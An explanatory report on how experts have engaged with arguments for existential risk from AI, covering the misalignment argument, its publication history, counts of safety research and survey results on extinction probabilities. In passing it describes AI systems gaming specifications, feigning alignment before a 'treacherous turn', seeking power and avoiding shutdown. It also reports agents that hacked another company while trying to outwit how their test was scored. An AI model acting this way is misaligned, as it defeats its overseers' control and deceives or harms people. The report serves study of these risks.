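# Expert engagement with arguments for existential risk from AI, and what surveys show

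## The arguments, the experts and what counts as engagement

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Writers have argued for decades that it deserves serious attention, but for most of that time few people who build AI systems took part in the discussion. The subject has since moved "from the margins to mainstream" debate, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 language models a standard survey question about extinction.

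Two surveys of AI researchers seem to conflict. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. In the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, 51 percent of respondents gave extinction or comparable disempowerment at least a 10 percent chance, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) used an open-ended question to ask more than 4,000 researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and about 3 percent named existential risk.

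Both results can be true. As Portfolio points out, a person can regard an extreme risk as far from negligible and still spend the working day on other problems. The two teams also used different samples and methods. But either number is easy to over-interpret without knowing which argument, if any, the surveyed researchers had in mind and what expertise they brought to it.

### The standard argument

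Versions differ in detail. Most of them concern misalignment, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend, and most fit this outline:

1. People will build AI systems that far exceed human abilities and that pursue goals.
2. The goals of such a system may be the wrong ones.
3. Wrong goals, of almost any kind, give the system reasons to seek power.
4. Humans may fail to correct the system in time.
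5. The resulting loss could be permanent.

The opening premise combines two claims, one about ability and one about goals. A researcher can accept the first but think that even very able systems will remain tools with no aims of their own.

The premise about wrong goals relies on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. A system that is very good at logistics could use that skill equally well to get vaccines to every village or to fill every warehouse on Earth with paper clips, and getting better at logistics would not make it switch from paper clips to vaccines. The thesis is a reply to people who expect a truly intelligent machine to notice that its goal is foolish. It shows only that intelligence would not rule out wrong goals, not that they are likely.

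To show that an existential catastrophe is likely, the argument needs claims about how developers train AI systems. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) point to specification gaming, in which a system follows the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose, and goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but diverges from it later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, make stronger claims. As summarized in the International Business Times article *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, they argue that the goals developers specify in training will stop mattering once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect the plans of a neural network that they have grown rather than designed.

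The argument that an AI with the wrong goals would seek power relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. Suppose a weather service tells a system to predict rainfall as accurately as possible. More computers would improve its predictions, and it can't predict anything if it is switched off, so it has a reason to obtain computers and to stay on, although nobody asked for either. The same would be true if it were predicting share prices. Seeking these means could bring a system into conflict with humans, who use the same resources. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunt version of this point from *Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that human bodies are themselves made of useful atoms and that people need many more resources to survive.

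An AI could have a reason to seek power without trying to seize it. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 some 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company while trying to solve a problem, and offers this as partial confirmation of the argument. SmartMania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, adds that outside investigators found the agents were mainly trying to learn how their test was scored and to outwit it. If the argument is right, we would expect AI systems to use harmful means to reach an assigned end. But by the investigators' account, the agents were trying to get a better score on a hacking test, which is much less than seeking lasting control over anything.

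People might fail to switch such a system off for technical reasons. Grey and Segerie describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system appears aligned during training and shows other priorities once it is capable enough. There are also institutional reasons. Companies that race each other have reasons to deploy a system before they have tested it properly, and the more decisions people hand over, the harder it becomes to take them back.

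An existential catastrophe differs from other catastrophes because it is permanent. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but leaves room for recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its potential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that the collapse of civilization does not imply extinction, since a process that wrecks global institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. Anyone who predicts literal extinction has to explain that mechanism. The broader claim of existential catastrophe depends less on it, because people could survive in large numbers and still have permanently lost control.

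Because the premises form a chain, the probability that they are all true is the product of the probability of each step, given the steps before it. Someone who puts each of the five steps at 60 percent arrives at 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. At 90 percent a step the product is 59 percent, and at 30 percent it is about 0.2 percent. Two researchers with moderately different views of each step can therefore reach very different final estimates, and someone can arrive at an answer near 10 percent while thinking every premise more likely true than false. A known weakness of the method is that splitting the argument into more steps can lower the product, unless the probability of each step is raised to match.

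The product also leaves out every other route to catastrophe. In 2024, AI Impacts published a list of ten arguments for existential risk, by Katja Grace and Nathan Young. In the case of misuse, a person could use an obedient system with no wrong goals to design a pathogen. In gradual disempowerment, economies and governments come to depend on AI and humans slowly lose influence over them, without any single system rebelling. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued for this scenario in a position paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues, according to the references in *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (2026). A researcher who rejects the five premises may still give a substantial probability to one of these other routes.

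### Who the experts are

No single profession has expertise in every question these arguments raise. Surveys usually define AI researchers as people who publish at the main machine-learning venues, whatever their subject. These researchers know how developers train AI systems and how those systems fail, which is directly relevant to whether a system ends up with the wrong goals. But a researcher doesn't learn to forecast the whole field decades ahead by working on speech recognition, and may never encounter arguments about power-seeking. O'Donovan and colleagues make a related criticism of ESPAI, saying that its organizers treat respondents as having privileged access to the knowledge that prediction requires.

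Even this group is not clearly defined. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues to the latest round of its survey, ESPAI. O'Donovan and colleagues wrote to researchers who had posted preprints in four areas of computer science, so their respondents include scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. The ESPAI sample probably includes few employees of the leading AI companies, since those companies publish less than they used to and 77 percent of the respondents to the open question worked in universities or research organizations.

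Safety researchers, whose main work is reducing risks from advanced AI, know the arguments best. But people who find the arguments weak mostly choose other work, so a high risk estimate from this group partly reflects who joins it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine-learning experience for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, often quoted without a time limit.) The safety researchers in the sample were more familiar than the others with safety concepts and slightly less familiar with standard machine-learning ones. They made up only 9 percent of the sample, about ten people, so this is weak evidence. Safety researchers also differ in their views. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, a forum post, counts several intellectual clusters, including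 academic machine learning, the campaign to pause AI and a group around the company Anthropic.

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. They are practised at weighing evidence and avoiding overconfidence, but they may know little about machine learning, and nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction. People who do know the field still disagree in their forecasts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts, and experts' uncertainty about their own answers for the other half.

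Philosophers can judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises and explain what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, but their training does not cover what goals current methods produce. Whether a survey asks philosophers or engineers can considerably affect its result. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in a poll Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012–2014, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of existential catastrophe at around 20 percent, while technical researchers put it at around 7 percent.

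Policy specialists know how regulators and companies behave under pressure, which is most of what the premise about human correction depends on, but they usually have to take the technical premises on trust. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts from many fields, sensibly limited participants to rating the severity and likelihood of risks within their own expertise. Under such a rule, many authors at a machine-learning conference might have to skip the extinction question.

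### Five senses of engagement

"Experts have not engaged with the arguments" can mean at least five things. An expert may not know an argument well enough to recognize it and say roughly how it goes. She may have heard it on a podcast but never read a text that sets it out. She may have published no response to it, favourable or hostile. She may not work on the problem. Or she may never have stated a probability for the risk.

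A hypothetical researcher, Hanna, writes papers on finding tumours in medical scans. She receives a survey by email and types 10 in the box about human extinction. She has fully engaged in the last of the five senses, and her answer will count in the headline figure. She hasn't engaged in any of the other four, since she has never heard of instrumental convergence, has read nothing on the subject, has published no reply and works on tumours. Her answer is neither dishonest nor careless, and may rest on a general sense that powerful technologies go wrong, but it isn't a judgement on the five premises.

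Field's respondents were, taken together, a little like Hanna. Of the 111, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. (Field's abstract gives a starker figure, that just 21 percent had heard of the term, but this does not square with his own table, in which 37 percent knew at least a little about it.)

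Worry is separate from all five senses of engagement. O'Donovan and colleagues measured priority when they asked for one chief worry. A researcher who has read the whole literature and puts the risk at 10 percent might still answer "misinformation". Views about the pace of development are also separate from engagement. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but a person could want that only because they are concerned about jobs.

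Some of the surprise at the survey results comes from confusing these things. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a forum post, describes the public tone of machine-learning researchers as "wildly out of step" with half of them giving a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. A commenter doubted that the survey data supported the inference. The doubt seems fair, because if many respondents resemble Hanna, a calm public tone is about what one would expect, since giving a number in a survey need not have changed anything else they think or do.

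### Medians, means and two sources of error

Survey teams usually summarize such numbers with a median, the middle answer when all are put in order, or a mean, the sum of the answers divided by their number. For probabilities of catastrophe, the two differ. Suppose five researchers answer 1, 2, 5, 12 and 60 percent. The median is 5 and the mean is 16. If the most worried researcher moves from 60 to 90, the mean rises to 22 and the median stays at 5. Real answers are skewed in the same way. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent on the general extinction question.

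Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a single response can change the median a lot. If 51 researchers answer 5 percent and 50 answer 10 percent, the median is 5 percent. If one researcher switches from 5 to 10, the median doubles, while the mean barely changes.

Neither summary can correct for errors introduced when the answers were collected. Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. It can run in either direction here, since researchers who find the topic silly may delete the invitation, and so may those who find it upsetting. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording, order or format of the questions. There is a large one in the latest round of ESPAI, where respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but gave the same chance to the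 automation of every occupation only by 2098, as Portfolio reports. The two definitions differ somewhat, but too little to explain a 56-year gap.

The two errors can both apply to the same person. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich read the ESPAI questions, objected to how they framed the subject and declined to answer. He had thought about the subject enough to object to the framing, but the survey includes no estimate from him.

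## Where the arguments were published and who answered them in print

Published writing is a better place than surveys to look for experts who took up the case for existential risk and either accepted it or explained where it fails. A researcher can answer a survey question in seconds, but a published reply takes weeks to write and shows which argument its author had in mind. For most of the past sixty years there were few such experts, and they tended to write in books, magazines and web forums that AI researchers had no professional reason to read.

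### From a newspaper to *Science*

The worry that machines might displace people is older than the computer. *AI risk bibliography draft*, a reading list on the forum LessWrong, includes Samuel Butler's "Darwin among the Machines", which a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed in 1863. By 1960 experts were arguing about a recognizably modern version of this worry. That year the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in the journal *Science* that people may be unable to intervene in a fast machine once they have started it, so they should make sure its purpose is the one they want. A few months later Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose draughts program had learned to improve its own play, published a refutation in the same journal. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and does only what people have instructed it to do. Later authors rarely got a reply like Samuel's, from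 an expert who had read the argument and denied one of its premises where its readers would see it.

The statistician I. J. Good published the next important step in 1965 in *Advances in Computers*, a series for computer scientists. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build an even better successor. The argument then moved outside computing, where the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge took it up in a 1983 essay. Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 paper, and in 2008 he co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that included a chapter on AI by Eliezer Yudkowsky.

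Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014, reached far more readers, and AI researchers answered it, mostly in the press. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, replied in *MIT Technology Review* in 2016 with a poll of eminent colleagues, most of whom thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered in the same magazine that Bostrom's case had never depended on superintelligence arriving soon. Russell then made the argument at length in *Human Compatible* (2019). As a co-author of the field's standard textbook, he was much harder to dismiss as an outsider, but his book was also for the general public, and the replies again came in general outlets. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell answered him in the *New York Times*, and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued with him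 in a Facebook thread.

These exchanges dealt with real disagreements. But a newspaper column is too short to lay out a chain of premises, and a graduate student searching the machine-learning literature would not have found any of the exchanges.

The machine-learning conferences did accept technical pieces of the programme. In 2016 Russell and his students presented a model at NeurIPS, one of the three largest of these conferences, in which a robot is uncertain what its human partner wants and has to learn it. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, published there in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in a broad class of simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps many options open, which usually includes not being switched off. The theorem gives instrumental convergence a precise form, but it applies to perfect strategies in small mathematical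 environments, and developers don't train neural networks by choosing a goal at random and then solving for the best strategy.

The most careful statement of the whole argument is Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is a large funder of work on AI risk. Carlsmith split the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold: 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Their product is about 5 percent. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

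Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews of the report and published them with the reviewers' own probabilities. The philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at about 0.00002 percent, and Nate Soares, who works on AI alignment, put it at at least 77 percent. All the reviewers had read the report closely, so their disagreement is very good evidence that informed readers can differ about the argument. But Open Philanthropy chose mainly philosophers and people who already worked on risks from AI, and no one who studies, for example, tumours in medical scans. The reviews are therefore rather poor evidence of what machine-learning researchers in general would say if they read the report.

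Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* directly for that field. They released it as a preprint in 2022, and ICLR, another of the three large conferences, accepted it for 2024. It restates the argument in terms of current training methods: a network rewarded for pleasing human raters could learn to deceive them, acquire goals that carry over to new situations, and pursue those goals by seeking power. In May 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a policy article by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and 22 others. It reported no experiments, but it presented loss of control to readers of the journal where Wiener had published 64 years earlier. It also estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety.

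### How many papers are about safety

That percentage depends heavily on what counts as safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a machine-learning model to identify safety articles in a very large body of scholarly literature. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 of them from 2018 to 2023, or about 2 percent of AI research. Newer data give a rough estimate of 3 percent, though some of the apparent rise may come from changes to the underlying database. ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019–2024, 21 percent of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO also lists 261,681 American articles on AI in general, 14 percent of the total, which implies nearly 1.9 million. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine over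 the same six years, so Hanna's broader field is more than three times the size of safety research.

Most of these safety articles have little to do with extinction. In *How we define AI safety tools*, ETO defines the field as research on making AI systems do their intended job in the real world with minimal side effects, which includes explainability, bias and resistance to malicious inputs as well as alignment. A paper about stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign would qualify. Carlsmith's report might not, because ETO leaves out research agendas and is less likely to include papers that mainly reframe a problem. ETO also excludes work on indirect effects (its example is an article on how widespread AI could eventually destabilize some governments), so it would probably exclude the argument for gradual disempowerment too. The 3 percent figure therefore greatly overstates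 the amount of work on existential risk, though it may omit some of the papers that argue about it most directly.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a LessWrong post, gives a narrower and more recent count, limited to three major machine-learning conferences. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2026. It counted safety, meaning misalignment and risks from frontier systems, separately from fairness, truthfulness and explainability.

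| Conference year | Share on safety | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (before NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

In 2019, the year *Human Compatible* came out, the three conferences included nine papers on safety. The share of safety papers rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, when it nearly tripled. Studies take time to complete and review, so much of the 2024 work probably began in the months after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

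The largest topics in the table are interpretability, which studies what happens inside a network, with 657 papers, and alignment training, with 457. Both have commercial value to a company that wants its chatbot to follow instructions and refuse to write malware, so the table doesn't measure how far concern about extinction has spread. Topics closer to the existential argument are much smaller. Papers on scheming and deception (34), agent foundations (27), keeping control of untrusted systems (9), strategy and forecasting (8) and deliberately built examples of misaligned models (5) total 83, about one in every 670 accepted papers. That sum probably understates the relevant work, since many interpretability researchers hope to catch a deceptive system one day. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* omits a score for relevance to existential risk on the grounds that language models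 judged it badly and even human judgements could conflict.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper from the neighbouring field of AI ethics, found a similar pattern in a different sample. Of the 2,182 safety papers it identified from 2020 to 2025, just 28 (1.3 percent) dealt with control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations or biological risk. The same four topics make up 4.3 percent of the safety papers in the LessWrong count. The two counts cover different years and venues and use different classifiers. With categories this small, a few dozen borderline papers can triple the result, so neither percentage should be taken as exact, though both are small.

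The authorship of the safety papers has also changed. In 2019, five of the nine had a verified link to a safety organization or one of its funders. In 2026, 150 of the 954 whose full text was available had such a link, or 16 percent. Open Philanthropy, which paid for Carlsmith's report, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers over the whole period, more than ten times as many as any other philanthropic funder but only about one safety paper in twenty. The search for these links misses some, perhaps a tenth of the affiliations. Even so, most of the growth came from researchers outside the small community that had made the argument, which is the best evidence in the printed record that safety has become an ordinary subject in machine learning.

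### Who cites the core texts

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, searched a database of scholarly literature for documents that mentioned "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk". They found 3,437, including some false matches, such as medical papers about a threat to a patient's life. The yearly number grew from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. AI was the largest single topic, slightly ahead of climate change. Citations can show whether authors at least know of a text, and *Superintelligence* had more citations than any of the other prominent works named in the study, including the paper that introduced the term "existential risk".

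Jehn and colleagues then grouped the documents by the references they share. The AI group overlapped heavily with a group of founding texts by Bostrom and others, which they attribute to the early authors' own interest in AI. *AI & Society*, a journal about the social side of the technology, published work from the AI group and was among the journals that published most often on these risks. The existential risk literature therefore cites its founders a great deal, but these results don't show how often people who train neural networks cite them. A paper on reward design that never uses the phrase "existential risk" would not be in the sample, even if *Human Compatible* had inspired it. The LessWrong count lists an analysis of who cites whom among its ideas for future work.

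The people best placed to write a critical reply, researchers in AI ethics, also publish in a largely separate literature. They study harms such as bias and surveillance, and many of them think talk of extinction draws attention away from those harms. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) mapped 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found 83.1 percent homophily, meaning that the great majority of links stayed within AI safety or within AI ethics. A handful of authors accounted for much of the contact between the two fields. With so few links, researchers in either field can criticize the other for years without having to respond to a reviewer from that field.

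### Reviews and replies

Two survey articles tried to judge the argument as a whole. Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) covered experiments, conceptual arguments and expert opinion. She found strong empirical evidence of specification gaming and a strong conceptual case that capable systems with wrong goals would seek power. But she knew of no public example of an AI system doing so, and called the evidence "concerning but inconclusive". The hacking by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 is closer to such an example than anything she could have cited, but it falls short of one because those agents were apparently after a better test score.

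Adam Bales, William D'Alessandro and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini wrote the other survey, *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk* (2024), for *Philosophy Compass*, a journal that introduces philosophers to current debates. They distinguished the argument from power-seeking and the "singularity hypothesis", Good's idea that human-level AI would set off rapid further progress, and discussed objections to each. The distinction is useful because many critics of the singularity hypothesis believe they have also refuted the argument from power-seeking. An AI system could seek power without a sudden explosion of intelligence, though such an explosion would make it harder to stop.

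By this time defenders of the argument had begun to complain about the shortage of opponents. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observed that critics were easy to find in interviews and opinion pieces, but that "hardly any scholarly publications" developed the opposing case rigorously. They therefore reconstructed three popular objections from press reports and blog posts and assessed those. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, so the group had some interest in finding the opposition weak. Their claim is also a little too strong. They name one exception themselves, by Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. Jehn and colleagues list two more papers that criticize the argument, and Thorstad has published a detailed attack on the singularity hypothesis. A fair description is that there are scholarly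 critics, most of them philosophers, and that one could read all their work in a week or two.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed the literature as sceptics in *AI going rogue?*. They searched two large academic databases in September 2024 and found 233 entries, which fell to 81 peer-reviewed papers after they removed duplicates and off-topic articles. For comparison, two machine-learning conferences accepted 999 safety papers in 2026 alone. They criticised many of the 81 papers for assuming that machines would become conscious or for calculating probabilities for events that nobody knows how to model, and found that almost none discussed the chips, money and political conditions that advanced AI would require.

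The criticism about the omission of material conditions seems right. But Bareis and colleagues searched for journal articles, which excluded the main texts. *Superintelligence* and *Human Compatible* are books, and a foundation published Carlsmith's report. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate. They showed that the peer-reviewed literature on AI and extinction is often poor, but anyone who wants to refute the argument still has to address the versions published elsewhere.

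The most recent reply is by a mathematician. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, traces the extinction warning to Vinge and to Good's 1965 article, and disputes the idea of runaway self-improvement. He grants that some current systems can rewrite parts of their own software, but argues that they do so within a framework and towards objectives that people gave them. He compares this with the attempt to create life in the laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components but have not got them to sustain one another. He is responding to the singularity hypothesis and says little about the later arguments about misaligned goals.

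Supporters published new work in 2026 as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cites Carlsmith, Russell and Ngo, and restates their concerns as conditional pathways, each with barriers that would have to fail. It defines a gap between what AI systems can do and what institutions can control, but says neither has an agreed measure. The paper makes the argument easier to examine but adds no new evidence that the pathways are likely.

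### What silence can mean

Most machine-learning researchers have published nothing for or against these texts. Some surely reject the argument and think it not worth a reply, much as physicists seldom write refutations of perpetual-motion machines. But if that were the usual reason, we would expect the median probabilities in anonymous surveys to be close to zero, and they are 5 to 10 percent.

Some experts haven't answered the arguments in print because they don't know them. Most of the respondents to Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence.

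Even a researcher with a good objection had few places to publish it. Machine-learning conferences favor measurable results, and *Whose Safety?* found that 93.8 percent of safety papers rely on automated metrics. An essay explaining why a premise is false has no such results to report. ICML opened a track for position papers only in 2024, and NeurIPS followed in 2025. The paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment appeared in the ICML track in 2025, which suggests that the earlier lack of a venue had kept some arguments on both sides of the debate from being published.

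People who agree with the arguments can be silent too. A researcher who finds Carlsmith persuasive may switch to interpretability without ever mentioning extinction in an abstract. Her papers would look the same as those of a colleague who dismisses the idea and studies interpretability because she enjoys it.

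## What AI researchers answer when asked for a probability

Surveys can reach the many researchers who have published nothing about the arguments. Since 2012, several teams have asked AI researchers how likely an existential catastrophe is. Among people who publish at the main machine-learning venues, the median answer has stayed between 2 and 10 percent, but some answer zero and others give a probability above 50 percent.

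### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited four groups to take a survey, two of them from conferences on speculative questions about AI. The survey asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person, will exist one day. Respondents then divided 100 percentage points among five long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad ("existential catastrophe"). The paper came out in 2014 and is now online as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025).

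| Group | Answered | Average probability of an extremely bad outcome | Median year for a 50% chance of such a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 2048 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 6% | 2050 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 2050 |
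| All | 170 of 549 | 18% | 2040 |

The overall figure of 18 percent depends heavily on this mix. Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, gave 72 of the 170 answers, and they presumably take the consequences of AGI more seriously than most AI researchers do. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) similarly criticizes the survey because only 29 respondents were leading AI experts and AGI researchers may be predisposed to expect high-level machine intelligence early. The AGI researchers did expect it eight to ten years earlier than the other groups.

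The most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave existential catastrophe an average probability of 8 percent, but this group had only 29 people, too few to support a firm conclusion. The survey reported means, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with the well-known medians from later surveys.

### Four rounds of one survey

For the first round of ESPAI, in 2016, AI Impacts and its collaborators invited everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of ICML or NeurIPS (then called NIPS), instead of surveying hand-picked groups. Of the 1,634 authors they contacted, 352 responded, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 2022 round used the same two conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team added four more venues in 2023 and received 2,778 responses. In December 2024 the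 team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, but it analysed only 1,580 because it had invited the other respondents by mistake, according to Portfolio.

The survey invitations are deliberately vague. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says that the 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and that the team paid respondents to raise the response rate.

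Four of the questions in ESPAI concern extinction or something comparable:

- The outcome question resembles Müller and Bostrom's. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". ESPAI's definition of such intelligence is more demanding, since the machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
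- The general question asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
- The control question asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the same thing.
- The 100-year question repeats the general question with a time limit of a century.

| Round | Responses | Response rate | Outcome question, median | General question, median and mean | Control question, median and mean | 100-year question, median and mean |
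|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | not asked | not asked | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5%, 15.7% | 10%, 20.5% | not asked |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5%, 16.2% | 10%, 19.4% | 5%, 14.4% |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | not given | 10%, 18.3% | pooled only | pooled only |

Portfolio, the source of the 2024 figures, reports answers to the general question separately but otherwise pools answers to the three questions about extinction or disempowerment. The mean of the 1,489 pooled answers was 18.2 percent. Of those respondents, 51 percent put the chance at 10 percent or higher, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or higher.

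In 2023, 655 people answered the 100-year question, and most of the more than 2,000 others were not shown it. Each respondent saw the outcome question and one of the other three, chosen at random. About half got the general question, and a quarter got each of the other two. AI Impacts reports that 97 percent of respondents answered some version of one type of question and 95 percent answered some version of the other.

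The median answer to the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion moved much less than that. The mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points. Because answers cluster on round numbers, a small shift was enough to move the median. In 2023, a little under half of those asked the general question said 10% or more, and in December 2024 at least half did. The 2024 survey is the latest large one, so it can't show how researchers reacted to events in 2025 and 2026, such as the hacking by OpenAI's agents.

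### Why the questions must stay separate

Extinction caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI, so the answer to the control question should never be higher than the answer to the general question. But it was higher in both years with separate results. In 2023 the mean was 19.4 percent for the control question and 16.2 percent for the general one, and a gap that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. Nobody saw both questions, so no individual was inconsistent. Perhaps naming a specific way for things to go wrong made extinction easier to imagine, or perhaps some respondents assumed that control had been lost and estimated only the probability that extinction would follow.

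Switching between the questions from one year to the next can change the apparent trend. In a widely watched talk in March 2023, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extinction from our inability to control AI. That figure came from the 2022 control question, which 162 people answered. Comparing it with the 5 percent median on the general question in 2023 would make it seem that concern halved in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and comparing it with the 10 percent median on the general question in 2024 would make it seem that nothing changed. The medians on the general question alone were 5 percent in 2022, 5 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024.

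Answers to the outcome question are even less suitable for combining with answers to the others. In 2023 its mean was 9.0 percent, not much more than half the mean on the general question, although the respondents came from the same pool. One likely reason is that the outcome question asks for five probabilities that add up to 100, so respondents have to leave room for the four milder outcomes, whereas the general question has a single blank box. Between 2022 and 2023 the mean on the outcome question fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the mean on the general question rose by half a point. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 10 percent on the outcome question also fell, from 48 to 38 percent.

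The newest results are also easy to misread as an enormous rise in alarm, because the 2023 and 2024 figures come from different questions. Grace and colleagues report that one in ten respondents in 2023 put at least 25 percent on an extremely bad outcome, using the outcome question. Portfolio reports that 26 percent of respondents in 2024 gave answers at or above that level, using the other three questions. We can roughly estimate what those three would have shown in 2023. On the general question, the median was 5 percent and the middle half of the answers covered 19 points, so the top quarter started between 19 and 24 percent. On the control question, it started at 29 percent or higher. The share of respondents at 25 percent or above on these questions was therefore probably already much closer to a quarter than to a tenth in 2023.

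Even the same question can get different answers in different surveys. A separate team put the outcome question to machine-learning researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2 percent for an extremely bad outcome. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reproduces the wording. A difference of a few points between surveys of this kind probably means little, since it seems unlikely that researchers became less worried after 2016 and more worried again by 2022.

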